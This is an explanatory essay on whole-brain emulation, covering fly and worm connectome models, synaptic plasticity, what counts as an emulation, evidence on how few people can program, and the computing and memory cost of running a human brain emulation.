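In September 2026, the release of the male fly map prompted a wave of hobby projects in which fly connectomes appeared to play video games or trade cryptocurrency. Mineault responded that "we have not uploaded flies". He found that most of the projects whose code he could examine did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that played Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had been trained so heavily on one song that it could not play others. Other projects attached a flexible, trainable program to the connectome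 that could perform the task regardless of the wiring.

Mineault was writing about these hobby projects, not Eon's fly. Eon's fly is better than most of them in one respect, because what it tastes changes the activity of the modelled brain, which then changes what the body does. But it has no hunger, no hormones and almost no way to learn. Whether it counts as uploaded depends on how you define uploading.

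### A worm with more detail and fewer neurons

BAAIWorm, a model of the roundworm, takes nearly the opposite approach. It came out in December 2024, according to the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*. It includes only 136 of the worm's 300 or so neurons, but it divides each into compartments less than 2 micrometres long and includes 14 types of ion channel. The neurons drive 96 muscles in a soft simulated body, and the body's movement changes the sensory input to the neurons. The virtual worm crawls towards a chemical in a zigzag, as real worms do.

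The model's detail is less well supported than it sounds. The team checked five neurons, each representing a type such as sensory or motor, against electrical recordings and used them to set the values for the rest. They used an optimiser to search for synapse strengths that would reproduce a real worm's activity, without requiring each synapse to match what is known about its transmitter. Zanichelli and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.076 between the model and real worms in how strongly pairs of neurons were correlated, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. Because the team tuned the model to reproduce this kind of activity, the error measures how well the tuning worked more than how well the model predicts anything new.

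BAAIWorm can't yet do much else that a worm does. A real worm switches between roaming and staying put, sleeps when it is ill or starving, and learns to avoid smells that it associates with harm. The model lacks more than half of the worm's neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that no simulation of the worm includes neuropeptides. The worm's nervous system is the best understood in biology, and researchers have had its wiring map since 1986, so the lack of a map can't be why the model is still this incomplete.

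### Plasticity and the frozen emulation

The fly model keeps the strength of every synapse fixed during a run, whereas synapses in a living brain change all the time, at very different speeds.

| Timescale | What changes | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds to seconds | A synapse that has just been active releases more or less transmitter the next time | Adjusts to rapid signals, and may help to hold information in mind briefly |
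| Minutes to hours | A synapse becomes stronger or weaker, depending on when the two neurons fired | Begins to store a new memory |
| Hours to days | Cells make proteins that stabilise the change, and adjust all their synapses to keep activity within limits | Keeps the memory, and keeps the circuit stable |
| Days to weeks | Neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones | Supports lasting memories and skills |

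Neuroscientists can write down some of the faster rules. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse gets stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. A common form of the rule is

Δw = A e^(−Δt/τ)

where Δw is the change in strength, Δt is the time between the two spikes, τ is about 20 milliseconds, and A is the largest possible change, positive for one order of firing and negative for the other. Spikes 10 milliseconds apart produce 61% of the largest change, and spikes 100 milliseconds apart produce less than 1%. Researchers can measure this with electrodes in two connected cells in an hour or so.

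To measure the rules by which synapses change over weeks, researchers would have to follow the same synapses in a living brain for that long and record the activity of the neurons on both sides. Recordings from large numbers of neurons usually last minutes or hours. In every animal that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed, the longest recordings cover less than a hundredth of a lifetime. A scan doesn't help much either, because it shows the brain at a single moment, so it may show that a synapse is large but not what made it grow.

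Mistakes in the slow rules are also hard to notice. Suppose a rule wrongly weakened every synapse by 1% a day. In an hour-long test the error would be about 0.04%, far too small to see, but after 100 days the shop manager's emulation would have lost almost two-thirds of its synaptic strength.

Modellers can avoid the problem by leaving plasticity out. The result is a frozen emulation, which can react but cannot learn because its connections never change. Eon's fly is close to this. Andregg says that its neuron model has no plasticity rules and that the fly can't form long-term memories. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) also use "frozen" to describe most of today's AI systems, which stop learning from experience once their training ends.

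A frozen emulation of the shop manager would still know whatever her connections had stored when she died, including how to run a shop. It might follow a sentence, since the brain can hold some information in ongoing activity, but it would lose that information when the activity changed. It would be more impaired than Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to remember new events after brain surgery in 1953, because he could still learn new physical skills with practice.

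In an intermediate case, an emulation with the fast rules but not the slow ones might learn something in the morning and lose it by the following week. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore grade models by whether they can learn over seconds, days or years.

### When a model counts as an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues propose a "minimal brain emulation" based on seven features of a model, and they place each feature on a scale from pure simulation to full emulation. The last column below shows where the fly model by Shiu and colleagues falls on each scale.

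| Feature | Pure simulation | Full emulation | The fly model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Artificial or random | Complete connectome with verified synapses | Real connectome, with gaps |
| Neurons included | A small circuit | The whole brain or the whole body | About 91% of the neurons in the finished FlyWire map |
| Cell types | One | Many, possibly including cells other than neurons | Two, excitatory and inhibitory |
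| Plasticity | None | Full, including the growth and loss of connections | None |
| Detail of each neuron | Simple units that do not spike | Many compartments | One point |
| Chemical modulation | None | Several systems that affect one another | None |
| Timing | None, or very coarse | Microseconds | Fine enough for single spikes |

The fly model passes the 90% threshold for a "whole brain", but it is at the simulation end of the scale for plasticity and chemical modulation. By this standard it isn't yet an emulation, and neither is Eon's fly. (Philip Shiu helped to write the 2025 report that set the standard, and also worked on Eon's fly.)

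One way to test a model's faithfulness is to hold back part of a recording and see whether the model can predict it. This is useful, but a model can do quite well without reproducing any of the brain's mechanisms. Zanichelli and colleagues describe artificial neural networks that learned from the recorded brain activity of 284 worms and could predict it up to about 20 seconds ahead, without any explicit model of the worm's cells. To predict about two minutes ahead, the networks would need recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

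A harder test is whether the model predicts how the brain responds to interference. Shiu and colleagues ran this test by activating or silencing neurons in living flies. A model fitted only to normal activity will probably fail it, because that activity doesn't show what happens when someone switches off a particular cell. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* notes that modeling a whole worm would require data from several kinds of experiment on each of many animals.

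Researchers can also put the model in a body and compare its behaviour with the animal's. As Eon's fly shows, they then need to know how much of the behaviour comes from the body's own controllers. Behaviour typical of the species is also weak evidence that a model has copied an individual, because two worms of the same age and sex can differ in up to half of their synaptic connections and still both crawl and feed normally.

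Nobody could run all of these tests on the shop manager. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once, even in the worm, and single-neuron recordings in people come from tiny areas of patients' brains. Her brain would also be gone by the time there was a model to compare with it. Researchers could still test her copy's behaviour. They could ask it about her childhood, her customers and her opinions, check the answers with people who knew her, and check that it failed at things she couldn't do. But they would learn little about whether it would still be like her after a year, which depends on the slow rules.

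### Whether wiring can capture a mind

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum doubts that a project like this can succeed. In *Everything and More* (2022), he argues that a wiring diagram is not enough to emulate a brain, and that emulation is attractive mainly because it seems to require nothing else.

His evidence is that the diagram omits chemical signals. Serotonin, dopamine and many neuropeptides can change how a neuron fires or silence a whole circuit, and in the worm they act on every neuron and synapse. Hormones from outside the brain also affect behaviour. A drug can make someone calm, excited or sleepy within minutes, probably without changing any connections. Two brains with the same connectome can therefore be in very different psychological states. Mandelbaum adds that lasting traits, such as energy or patience, may also depend on this chemistry.

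However, an emulation may include more than wiring. Sandberg and Bostrom left the level of detail open, and Zanichelli and colleagues listed chemical modulation as a feature. On this view, the fly model's failure with Usnea is a reason to add neuropeptides to the model rather than give up.

Mandelbaum anticipates this reply. He accepts that someone who thinks the mind is a matter of function could look for the relevant functions below the level of the neuron. But he objects that the finer the detail that matters, the more there is to scan and understand. If the copy had to be accurate molecule by molecule, he thinks the project would be hopeless for a very long time.

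That last step depends on how much of the chemistry an emulation needs. To include dopamine's effect on a neuron, a modeller might need to know which receptors the neuron has, how much dopamine reaches it, and how its firing changes as a result. This is much more information than a synapse count, including some that an electron microscope would not show, but far less than the position of every molecule. Nobody has yet shown, even in the worm or the fly, that this level of detail is enough.

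Mandelbaum also has an argument that applies to emulations at any level of detail. According to one theory of consciousness, only a brain made of the right biological material can have experiences. If this is true, and wanting something requires feeling something, then an emulation would have no desires. He thinks it might not have beliefs either, because part of what makes a state a belief is that it combines with desires to produce action. Such an emulation could still compute, but nobody would know how to operate it.

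This argument is weaker against an emulation that reproduces the causes of behaviour. When the shop manager gets up to serve a customer, signals in her brain make her muscles move. If the model covers everything that affects those signals, including the chemistry of motivation, the copy will get up too, whether or not it feels anything. But if the makers leave that chemistry out, Mandelbaum's prediction could come true for a more ordinary reason, because the copy might know how to run the shop but never act on that knowledge.

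## Why a copy of an average person would not program well

If the scan and the model both work, the shop manager's emulation will think, remember and decide as she did. Very few people can program, and a faithful copy starts with only the skills the original had, even though it is software running on an enormous computer.

### Running on a computer without understanding computers

Running on processors would not teach an emulation how they work, just as having a brain doesn't teach people how brains work. Aristotle, for example, thought the brain cooled the blood. Anatomists discovered neurons by staining tissue and looking at it under a microscope, not by introspection.

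Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* describes a similar gap in arithmetic. To catch a ball, a brain has to solve what amounts to a set of complicated equations in milliseconds, but most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. The essay compares this to a child whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it only runs Minecraft, a game about building things from blocks. She builds a calculator out of Minecraft blocks to do her homework, but it only does a few operations per second, however fast the computer is. In the same way, the computer running the shop manager's emulation would do a vast number of multiplications every second to update her neurons, but the emulation would still want a calculator to work out a discount.

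Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, imagines a company that announces a human-level AI and lets you try it. It can't multiply 317 by 913 or memorise your phone number. The makers explain that most people can't do these things either, so their AI is human-level. Yampolskiy argues that "human-level" and "general" are different standards, because humans are bad at many tasks. A brain emulation would also be human-level without being general, and an emulation of most people would be unable to program.

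The emulation couldn't see its own code either. It would learn about the world through its modelled senses, so it couldn't access the files it consists of unless its makers gave it a screen. An old game running on an emulated console similarly has no access to the modern computer running the emulator. Even with a screen, the shop manager's emulation wouldn't be able to make sense of the files.

An emulation of a programmer would do better, but its ability to improve itself would still be limited. Its files would contain a simulator, with rules for updating neurons and synapses, and a table of numbers describing perhaps a hundred trillion connections. A good programmer might make the simulator run faster. But to make the emulated person more intelligent, the programmer would have to know which numbers to change, and being that person would not help them work that out.

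The makers could also connect the shop manager's emulation to a calculator or to an AI system that writes code. She could have used the same tools when she was alive, so they would give her copy no special advantage.

### How few people can program

Nobody gives whole populations a programming test, so the available figures count people who say they have written code or who work on software. Eurostat's *Young people* (2024) reports on a household survey of EU residents aged 16 to 74 about what they had done with computers in the previous three months. Eurostat's *EU girls excel in digital skills, but trail in coding* (2026) gives newer results for teenagers from the same survey.

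Two companies have estimated the number of developers worldwide. *Global Developer Population* (2025), by the market research firm SlashData, combines the firm's own surveys of developers with employment statistics and activity on websites that programmers use. SlashData's *There are 47.2 million developers in the world* (2025) breaks down a slightly earlier count. *Developer Ecosystem Data Playground*, by the programming tools company JetBrains, is based mainly on national labour statistics. The worldwide percentages below assume a population of 8.2 billion.

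| Source | Who counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eurostat, 2023 | EU residents aged 16–74 who wrote any code in the last three months | 7% |
| Eurostat, 2023 | The same, aged 16–29 | 13% |
| Eurostat, 2025 | EU internet users aged 16–19 who wrote any code in the last three months | 14.9% |
| SlashData, late 2025 | Anyone involved in software projects, paid or not | 48.4 million, or 0.6% of the world |
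| SlashData, early 2025 | Professional developers only | 36.5 million, or 0.4% |
| JetBrains, 2024 | Professional developers only | 19.6 million, or 0.2% |

The European percentages are so much higher partly because programmers tend to live in rich countries. Western Europe and North America have about 40% of the developers SlashData counts. Eurostat also assumes that anyone who has done an activity has the skill, so a teenager who typed in a short program for homework counts as much as a professional, though a programmer who retired a year ago doesn't count at all. Among 16-to-19-year-olds, 19.8% of boys and 10.0% of girls had written code. Both figures were higher than the rate for all adult internet users, fewer than one in ten of whom wrote any code in 2025.

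A European picked at random is much more likely to struggle with computers than to program them. According to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026), 40% of people in the EU lacked basic digital skills in 2025.

The two worldwide estimates of the number of professional developers differ by a factor of almost two, largely because there is no agreed definition of a developer. SlashData includes anyone involved in a software project, even people who build applications with visual tools and never write code. JetBrains counts by occupation and leaves out students and hobbyists, but its American figures include statisticians and software testers. It also warns that its forecasts miss the true number by 14% on average. These uncertainties matter little here, because even by the highest count, developers are less than 1% of the world's population.

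AI researchers are even rarer. Almost half of the developers in SlashData's data work on web applications, and most of them have presumably never designed an AI system.

If one adult from the EU were chosen at random for scanning, there would be a 93% chance that the person hadn't written any code in the last three months. If ten were chosen, the chance that at least one had done so would be about 52% (1 − 0.93¹⁰). The rarity of programmers therefore matters much less for a project that scans dozens of people than for one that scans a single random person.

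These figures don't show whether the other 93% lack the ability or only the experience. The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* comes closest to testing the ability. It measures adaptive problem solving, which means reaching a goal when the situation changes along the way, among people aged 16 to 65 in 31 mostly rich countries and regions. The average score was 251 out of 500, in Level 2 of the OECD's scale. Adults at Level 2 can work through several steps if the problem is well structured and has one goal, and can cope with changes that are obvious and come one at a time. About 68% of adults are at this level or lower.

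Only 5.0% reach Level 4, the highest. They can deal with badly defined problems, pick out what matters from a lot of information, and notice when an unannounced change means they have to start again. This sounds much like debugging, where a programmer changes one part of a program and another part stops working with no indication why.

But the OECD's test contains no programming, and many programmers may score below Level 4. In Korea, which has a large software industry, less than 1% of adults reached that level. The results are more useful for describing the shop manager, who, with a median score, would handle tasks with a clear goal and a few known steps but have trouble with the open-ended problems that make up much of AI research.

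### Where programming sits in the brain

If programmers had a brain region that other people did not have, we could say what the shop manager's emulation lacked. Two teams used functional MRI to look for the regions involved in programming, and published their results on the same day in December 2020.

In *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* (2020), Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues asked 24 adults who could program in Python to read short programs in a brain scanner and predict their output. For comparison, the participants also solved problems with the same content written as English sentences. Another 19 adults did the same with ScratchJr, a picture-based programming language for children aged five to seven.

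The researchers studied two brain networks. One is the "multiple demand" system, a set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes that becomes active during almost any difficult task. They located it in each person with a memory test. The other is the language system, which they located by having people read sentences and lists of made-up words.

The multiple demand system responded more strongly to code than to the English versions, even though people generally took longer over the English. For Python, 17 of the system's 20 regions showed this stronger response. The language system responded only weakly to Python, and no more strongly to ScratchJr than to made-up words. Ivanova and colleagues found no region of the multiple demand system that specialised in code.

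Liu, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, scanned 15 expert programmers with an average of 11 years' experience. The programmers read a short Python function with an input and a possible output, and judged whether the output was right. In the control task, they remembered lines of scrambled code. Real code activated a network mostly in the left frontal and parietal lobes. This network overlapped more with the regions that the same people used for formal logic than with those they used for maths, language or a simple attention task. A classifier could also distinguish reading a loop from reading an "if" statement by the pattern of brain activity, with 65–68% accuracy in the main regions, compared with 50% for guessing.

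Ivanova and colleagues found activity on both sides of the brain, and Liu and colleagues found it mainly on the left, but they used different comparisons. Ivanova and colleagues subtracted the response to the same problem in English, which left only the effort of reading code. Liu and colleagues compared real code with scrambled code, which contains no problem to solve, so their result also includes the work of figuring out what the program does. Ivanova and colleagues found that this work activates the left side more, so the two results are compatible.

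Yun-Fei Liu and Marina Bedny later scanned the brains of 22 students before and after their first Python course, in *Learning to program "recycles" preexisting frontoparietal population codes of logical algorithms* (2025). After the course, reading Python activated a reasoning network in the left frontal and parietal lobes. But the same network had responded before the course when the students read plain-English descriptions of the programs, and its activity already differed between loops and "if" statements. The students seem to have learned a new notation for a kind of reasoning they could already do.

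The shop manager has this network too, and uses it whenever she works out what to do if a delivery is late. The skill she lacks probably depends on fine connections within it, which functional MRI is too coarse to show. No one knows how to recognise those connections in a connectome either, so the makers of her emulation couldn't tell from the scan whether she was a programmer, let alone add the missing skill.

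### Not having learned, and not being able to learn

The shop manager has never tried to learn programming. Her aptitude for it is a separate matter, and it affects how long her emulation might remain unable to program.

University courses offer some evidence. Jens Bennedsen and Michael Caspersen surveyed teachers for *Failure Rates in Introductory Programming* (2019) and found that 28% of students, on average, failed their first programming course. *Pass Rates in Introductory Programming and in Other STEM Disciplines*, a working group's report from the same year, gives a pass rate of about 75%, which was towards the low end for introductory STEM courses but not dramatically low.

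Most students who take a first programming course pass it, but they had the grades to get into university, and many of them chose the subject. A pass also means only that they can write small programs. A random sample of adults would probably do worse, and far fewer of them would become good enough to work as programmers.

*Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages* (Prat, Madhyastha and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of what predicts success in learning to program. The researchers first tested 36 people's reasoning, memory, arithmetic and aptitude for foreign languages, and recorded the electrical activity of their brains at rest. They then gave the participants ten 45-minute lessons in Python and measured how fast they learned, how well they could write a program, and how much they knew about the language afterwards.

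On average across the three outcomes, reasoning and working memory explained 34% of the differences between people, language aptitude another 17%, resting brain activity 10%, and skill with numbers only 2%. The language result may be compatible with the imaging studies, in which the language system had little to do with code. People who read code fluently may no longer need abilities that helped them learn it, and a test of language aptitude also measures how well someone picks up rules and unfamiliar symbols.

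A sample of 36 is small for a model with so many predictors, and seven and a half hours of lessons only makes someone a beginner. Still, the study suggests that the shop manager, who is average at reasoning, would learn more slowly than many of the people who now become programmers, though it gives no reason to think she couldn't learn.

Some teachers have believed the much stronger claim that people divide into those who can program and those who never will. The best-known statement of this view is *The Camel Has Two Humps*, a draft paper that Saeed Dehnadi and Richard Bornat circulated in 2006. Before students had learned any programming, Dehnadi tested them on what happens to the values of two variables, a and b, after an instruction such as "a = b". The students couldn't know the right answer, but some applied the same rule to every question, even if it was wrong, while others switched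 rules between questions. The consistent students were much more likely to pass the course. The paper claimed that the test could separate future programmers from everyone else before teaching began.

Bornat withdrew this claim in *Camels and Humps: A Retraction* (2014). He wrote that Dehnadi had not found a test of programming aptitude, and that he and Dehnadi had not shown that nature matters more than teaching. He still thought the consistency some students showed was real, but he considered it a tendency among learners rather than a division between two kinds of people.

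If there were two kinds of people, grades in programming courses should form two humps, one for each kind. *Evidence That Computer Science Grades Are Not Bimodal* (Patitsas, Berlin and colleagues, 2016) analysed 778 sets of final grades from a large university and found that only 5.8% tested positive for more than one hump. Such tests usually give false positives about 5% of the time, so this is close to what we would expect if none of the sets had two humps.

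They also showed ambiguous graphs to 53 computer science professors. Professors who believed some students are born with an advantage in the subject were more likely to see two humps, as were those the researchers had reminded of the theory beforehand.

A single hump in the grades doesn't prove that everyone can learn to program, because ability could vary enormously without falling into two groups. The grades also come only from people who enrolled and stayed to the end. But nothing here supports the idea that the shop manager belongs to a separate class of people who can't be taught. It is safer to assume that she could learn to write simple programs with some effort but would probably not become an AI researcher. Her emulation would start in the same position and could improve only if the model included the plasticity that learning requires.

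### Whether a copied programmer would still program

The argument so far is about a perfect copy. A real copy would have errors, so even an emulation of an expert programmer might be unable to program.

Small mistakes matter more in programming than in most of what people do, because a single missing symbol can stop a program from running. Programmers also have to keep several things in mind at once, such as what each variable currently contains and which other parts of the program depend on it.

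*Need for Sleep* (2020), by Fucci, Scanniello and colleagues, gives some idea of how sensitive programming is to the programmer's condition. It tested 45 undergraduates on a programming task, 23 of whom had agreed to stay awake the night before while the other 22 slept as usual. Judged by how much of each program worked correctly, the sleepless students' programs were about 50% worse. These students also did less work in the programming software, had more trouble following the required method (writing a test for each piece of code before the code itself), and had to fix more syntax errors.

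This comparison is useful because one night without sleep leaves a person's wiring almost unchanged. The sleepless students still had the connections that stored their knowledge of programming. The lack of sleep had mostly changed their brains' chemistry and activity, which scans capture worst. An emulation with a perfect connectome and slightly wrong chemistry might therefore resemble a programmer who never sleeps.

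But the experiment doesn't establish that this would happen. The students chose whether to stay awake, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. For example, some of the sleepless students may have cared less about the task. They were also novices, and experts can rely more on habit. The experiment didn't test other kinds of work, so we can't conclude that programming suffers more from tiredness than running a shop does. Nobody knows whether an emulation's errors would resemble the effects of a sleepless night, the effects of a stroke, or nothing that has ever happened to a human brain.

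The sleep-deprived students could presumably still have talked about their childhoods and friends. If the makers of an emulation tested it mainly through conversation, as they might for lack of a better test, it could seem like a good copy and still fail at the original person's job.

Without plasticity, an emulation of a programmer would still know Python, but a software project takes weeks, and the emulation would forget each day's work by the next morning.

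Errors like these do not make a strong case for human-level AI that cannot program. Programming relies heavily on the same brain regions as other difficult thinking, so an error that ruined it would probably also lower the emulation's scores on reasoning tests. The emulation might then be less intelligent than an average person, and so not human-level AI. The shop manager is a clearer example because her copy has no errors.

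### Whose brain would be scanned

So far the shop manager has stood for someone picked at random, but nobody would spend $100 billion, Schons's rough estimate for the first human connectome, to map the brain of such a person.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future economy of emulations, Hanson argues that most emulations would be copies of the few hundred most productive humans, because scanning a brain is expensive but copying the resulting file is cheap. An employer who needs a thousand accountants could run a thousand copies of the best one. The same thing happened to musicians when recordings let everyone listen to the same few singers.

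If Hanson is right, a typical emulation would be very good at some valuable job. Software development is one of the most obvious jobs for a worker without a body, so a large share of emulations would be excellent programmers, and nobody would copy the shop manager.

However, his argument applies to a mature market, in which many people have already been scanned and employers can compare the results. The first emulation would come before such a market existed. Since scanning destroys the brain, a leading AI researcher at the height of her career would have to agree to die for a copy that might not work. Doctors and courts in most countries would also forbid it. The first subjects would more likely be people who were about to die anyway, or who had died and left their brains in storage.

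Such people are mostly old, so they are less likely to be able to program. Eurostat found that people under 30 were almost twice as likely as the overall population to have written code. In the OECD survey, people aged 55 to 65 scored lower than younger adults in problem solving, literacy and numeracy. A long illness, or a few minutes without oxygen at death, might further damage the brain before anyone could preserve it.

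But the people who have arranged to have their brains preserved are not typical of their age group. Cryonics organisations store the bodies or heads of several hundred people at very low temperatures, in the hope that someone will be able to revive them. One of these people is Hal Finney, a programmer who worked on the early versions of Bitcoin and died in 2014 of a disease that paralyses the muscles. In *Bitcoin and Me* (2013), he described still writing code with an eye tracker, though far more slowly than before. It is unclear whether anyone could recover his skills from his frozen brain, because it did not go through the kind of fixation that connectome researchers use.

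A sponsor who wanted a programmer could probably find one who was dying. At a rough guess, two in every thousand people of working age die each year. At that rate, almost 100,000 of the world's 48 million developers would die each year. Far fewer would be willing, have an illness that had spared the brain, and be close enough to a team that could preserve it, but the sponsor would need only one.

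The sponsor's goals therefore matter more than how rare programmers are. A company that hoped to sell the emulation's work would look for a programmer or some other expert. A medical institute might choose the donor with the best-preserved brain, whatever the donor's profession. A government might prefer someone whose family was sure to consent, or someone with no dangerous skills. If the institute or the government chose the donor for these reasons, the first emulation would quite likely be unable to program, because most people can't.

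A faithful emulation of a randomly chosen person of average ability would therefore very likely be unable to program when first switched on. The first human emulation may be like this, but there is too little evidence to estimate the probability. Even the first emulation is more likely to be unable to do AI research than unable to program, because most programmers have never done any AI research. If a sponsor chose a dying web developer, for example, the emulation could write code but would still have to learn how to build a better AI.

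## What an emulation would cost to run, and whether it could learn to program

The shop manager's emulation might learn to program by taking a course, as a person can. The course would take months of the emulation's experience, and the emulation's makers would have to pay for every hour. The price depends on how many computer chips it takes to run a brain and how fast they can run it.

### Counting the operations

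A simulator moves a brain forward in small steps, typically 0.1 milliseconds long, and at each step it calculates the new state of every neuron and synapse. To keep pace with a living brain it has to get through 10,000 steps a second, so the arithmetic it needs is

operations per second = steps per second × (neurons × operations per neuron + synapses × operations per synapse)

Zanichelli and colleagues consider two scenarios. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, like those in the fly model, and synapses that produce a pulse of fixed shape. In the more detailed one, each neuron has five compartments modeled with Hodgkin-Huxley equations, and each synapse becomes briefly stronger or weaker after use.

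In 2026 one author, working with the help of an AI model, used data from the detailed scenario to make a rough estimate of what an emulation would cost to run. On those figures a neuron takes about 345 operations per step and a synapse only 8, but there are far more synapses. The author assumes 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses:

neurons: 10,000 × 86 billion × 345 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷

synapses: 10,000 × 170 trillion × 8 ≈ 1.36 × 10¹⁹

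The emulation would need about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second in total, 98% of them for synapses, so simplifying the neuron models would reduce the total by at most about 2%. Even if each synapse took only one operation per time step, the synapses alone would need 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.

These estimates could be far off, because nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom gave a range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on the level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that realistic neurons might need hundreds of compartments instead of five. With 500 compartments, simulating the neurons would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, more than simulating the synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues also put the number of synapses in a human brain anywhere between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion. The most precise count they cite, 164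 trillion, covers only the neocortex, so 170 trillion for the whole brain is probably low.

### Carlsmith's much smaller number

Carlsmith (2020) concludes in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* that 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain does. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to know when AI might match people at various tasks. His figure is 14,000 times lower than the one for the detailed scenario. Spread over 170 trillion synapses, it allows each one about six operations a second, compared with 80,000 in the detailed scenario.

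Some of the gap comes from the method of counting. Most neurons fire only a few times a second, so a synapse has nothing new to transmit in nearly all of the 10,000 steps. A simulator that updated each synapse only when a signal arrived would need far fewer operations.

The rest comes from the question Carlsmith asked, which was how much computing it takes to do what a brain can do. He could therefore leave out any mechanism that makes no difference to performance. A system with the amount of computing he estimated might run a shop as well as the manager does, but it wouldn't need her memories or her way of talking to customers. An emulation has to keep these, so it also has to keep the synapses that store them.

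Nvidia's H100, a chip that many AI companies use, can do about 67 trillion operations a second of the kind a brain simulation needs. It is much faster at multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of what a language model does, but a brain's connections are too sparse and irregular for a simulation to use that speed. Reaching Carlsmith's figure would take about 15 of these chips, if someone had the right program to run on them. The detailed scenario would take about 209,000.

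### Why memory matters more than arithmetic

Those 209,000 chips would spend most of their time waiting for data. If each synapse's current state takes 16 bytes, all the synapses together take 2.7 petabytes (2.7 million gigabytes). An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so 34,000 chips could hold everything. But to update every synapse at every step, the chips would have to read all of this data 10,000 times a second, or 27 billion gigabytes a second. One H100 reads about 3,000 gigabytes a second, so the job would take nine million chips.

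The imbalance has been growing for decades. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the peak arithmetic speed of hardware triples every two years, while memory speed grows 1.6-fold and the speed of connections between chips grows 1.4-fold. Over ten years, that makes arithmetic 243 times faster, memory about 10 times faster and the connections about 5 times faster.

Connections between chips matter because a neuron's targets may be on any chip. When a neuron fires, the simulator has to find every synapse it feeds and deliver the signal before the affected neurons need it. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) showed that this communication can limit speed even in a small network. The team simulated a standard model of one square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 simple neurons and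 300 million synapses, on chips that keep their memory next to the processors. Four chips ran it 22.7 times faster than real time, a record. When the team doubled the number of chips, the best speed fell to 15.6 times, because the extra communication took more time than the extra processors saved. Updating the neurons took the smallest share of the time.

An event-driven simulator avoids much of this traffic. It updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, calculating in one step how the synapse has changed since the last signal. Each update takes about 100 operations instead of 8, but if neurons fire once a second, each synapse needs one update a second instead of 10,000. The synapses then need 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second in total, and the neurons account for most of the arithmetic. The simulator still has to keep every synapse in memory, even inactive ones.

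### The largest simulations so far

The largest simulation of a whole human brain is Fudan University's network, which is based on one researcher's MRI scan and described in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022). It had 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, and ran on 14,012 graphics chips. One second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute when the neurons fired about 7 times a second on average, and 118.8 seconds when they fired 30 times. The often-repeated figure of 1/120 of real time is the slowest case.

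The simulation is better evidence about computers than about brains, because it left out a good deal. Its synapses had no delays and never learned, and it had less than a third of the 170 trillion synapses in the cost estimate. It also used time steps of 1 millisecond, ten times longer than those in the detailed scenario. After the team tuned the network to the researcher's own brain scans, its activity at rest matched them closely, but such scans average over thousands of neurons.

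A newer project may surpass it in connections. Futurism reports that a team has shown that a network the size of the human cerebral cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, can run on the supercomputer JUPITER. So far the team has demonstrated only that the network scales to this size, and has yet to run the full simulation. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a smaller but more detailed simulation of a mouse cortex. It has fewer than ten million neurons, all biologically realistic, and 26 billion synapses. A human brain has at least 6,500 times as many synapses.

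### Twenty thousand chips at $40,000 an hour

The 2026 estimate assumes an event-driven simulator, so the number of chips depends on how much memory the emulation needs. The estimate includes the long-term plasticity that forms new memories, which Zanichelli and colleagues leave out of both their scenarios. A synapse that learns must store a record of its recent activity, which roughly doubles the memory it needs. Storing some numbers less precisely brings the total back down to about 3.5 petabytes, or some 40,000 chips. Removing many of the weakest synapses then reduces this to about 20,000 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, the emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour.

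That last saving is hard to justify for a copy of a particular person. Nobody has tested what happens to a brain model that loses its weakest synapses, and some of the shop manager's memories may depend on them. Without that saving, the price is about $80,000 an hour.

Other inputs also seem to favour a low cost. If the brain has 1,000 trillion synapses, the top of Zanichelli and colleagues' range, the emulation would need almost six times as much memory and about 120,000 chips. The author also assumes that neurons fire once a second on average, while recordings from human cortex and hippocampus at rest range from 0.5 to 4 times a second. Even at once a second, reading and writing the active synapses could occupy 12,000 to 36,000 chips, because chips are slow at fetching scattered data. At three times a second, the traffic would triple and memory speed would probably become the limit again.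 Zanichelli and colleagues expected the detailed scenario to need a cluster close in capability to xAI's Colossus, which had 100,000 H100s at the time. So $40,000 an hour is more likely to be too low than too high for today's hardware, though cheaper chips could reduce the cost later.

Electricity would be a small part of the cost. Schöfmann and colleagues measured about 13 billionths of a joule for each signal that reached a synapse. If each of 170 trillion synapses received one signal a second, the emulation would use 2.2 megawatts, compared with about 20 watts for a living brain. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost a little over $200 an hour.

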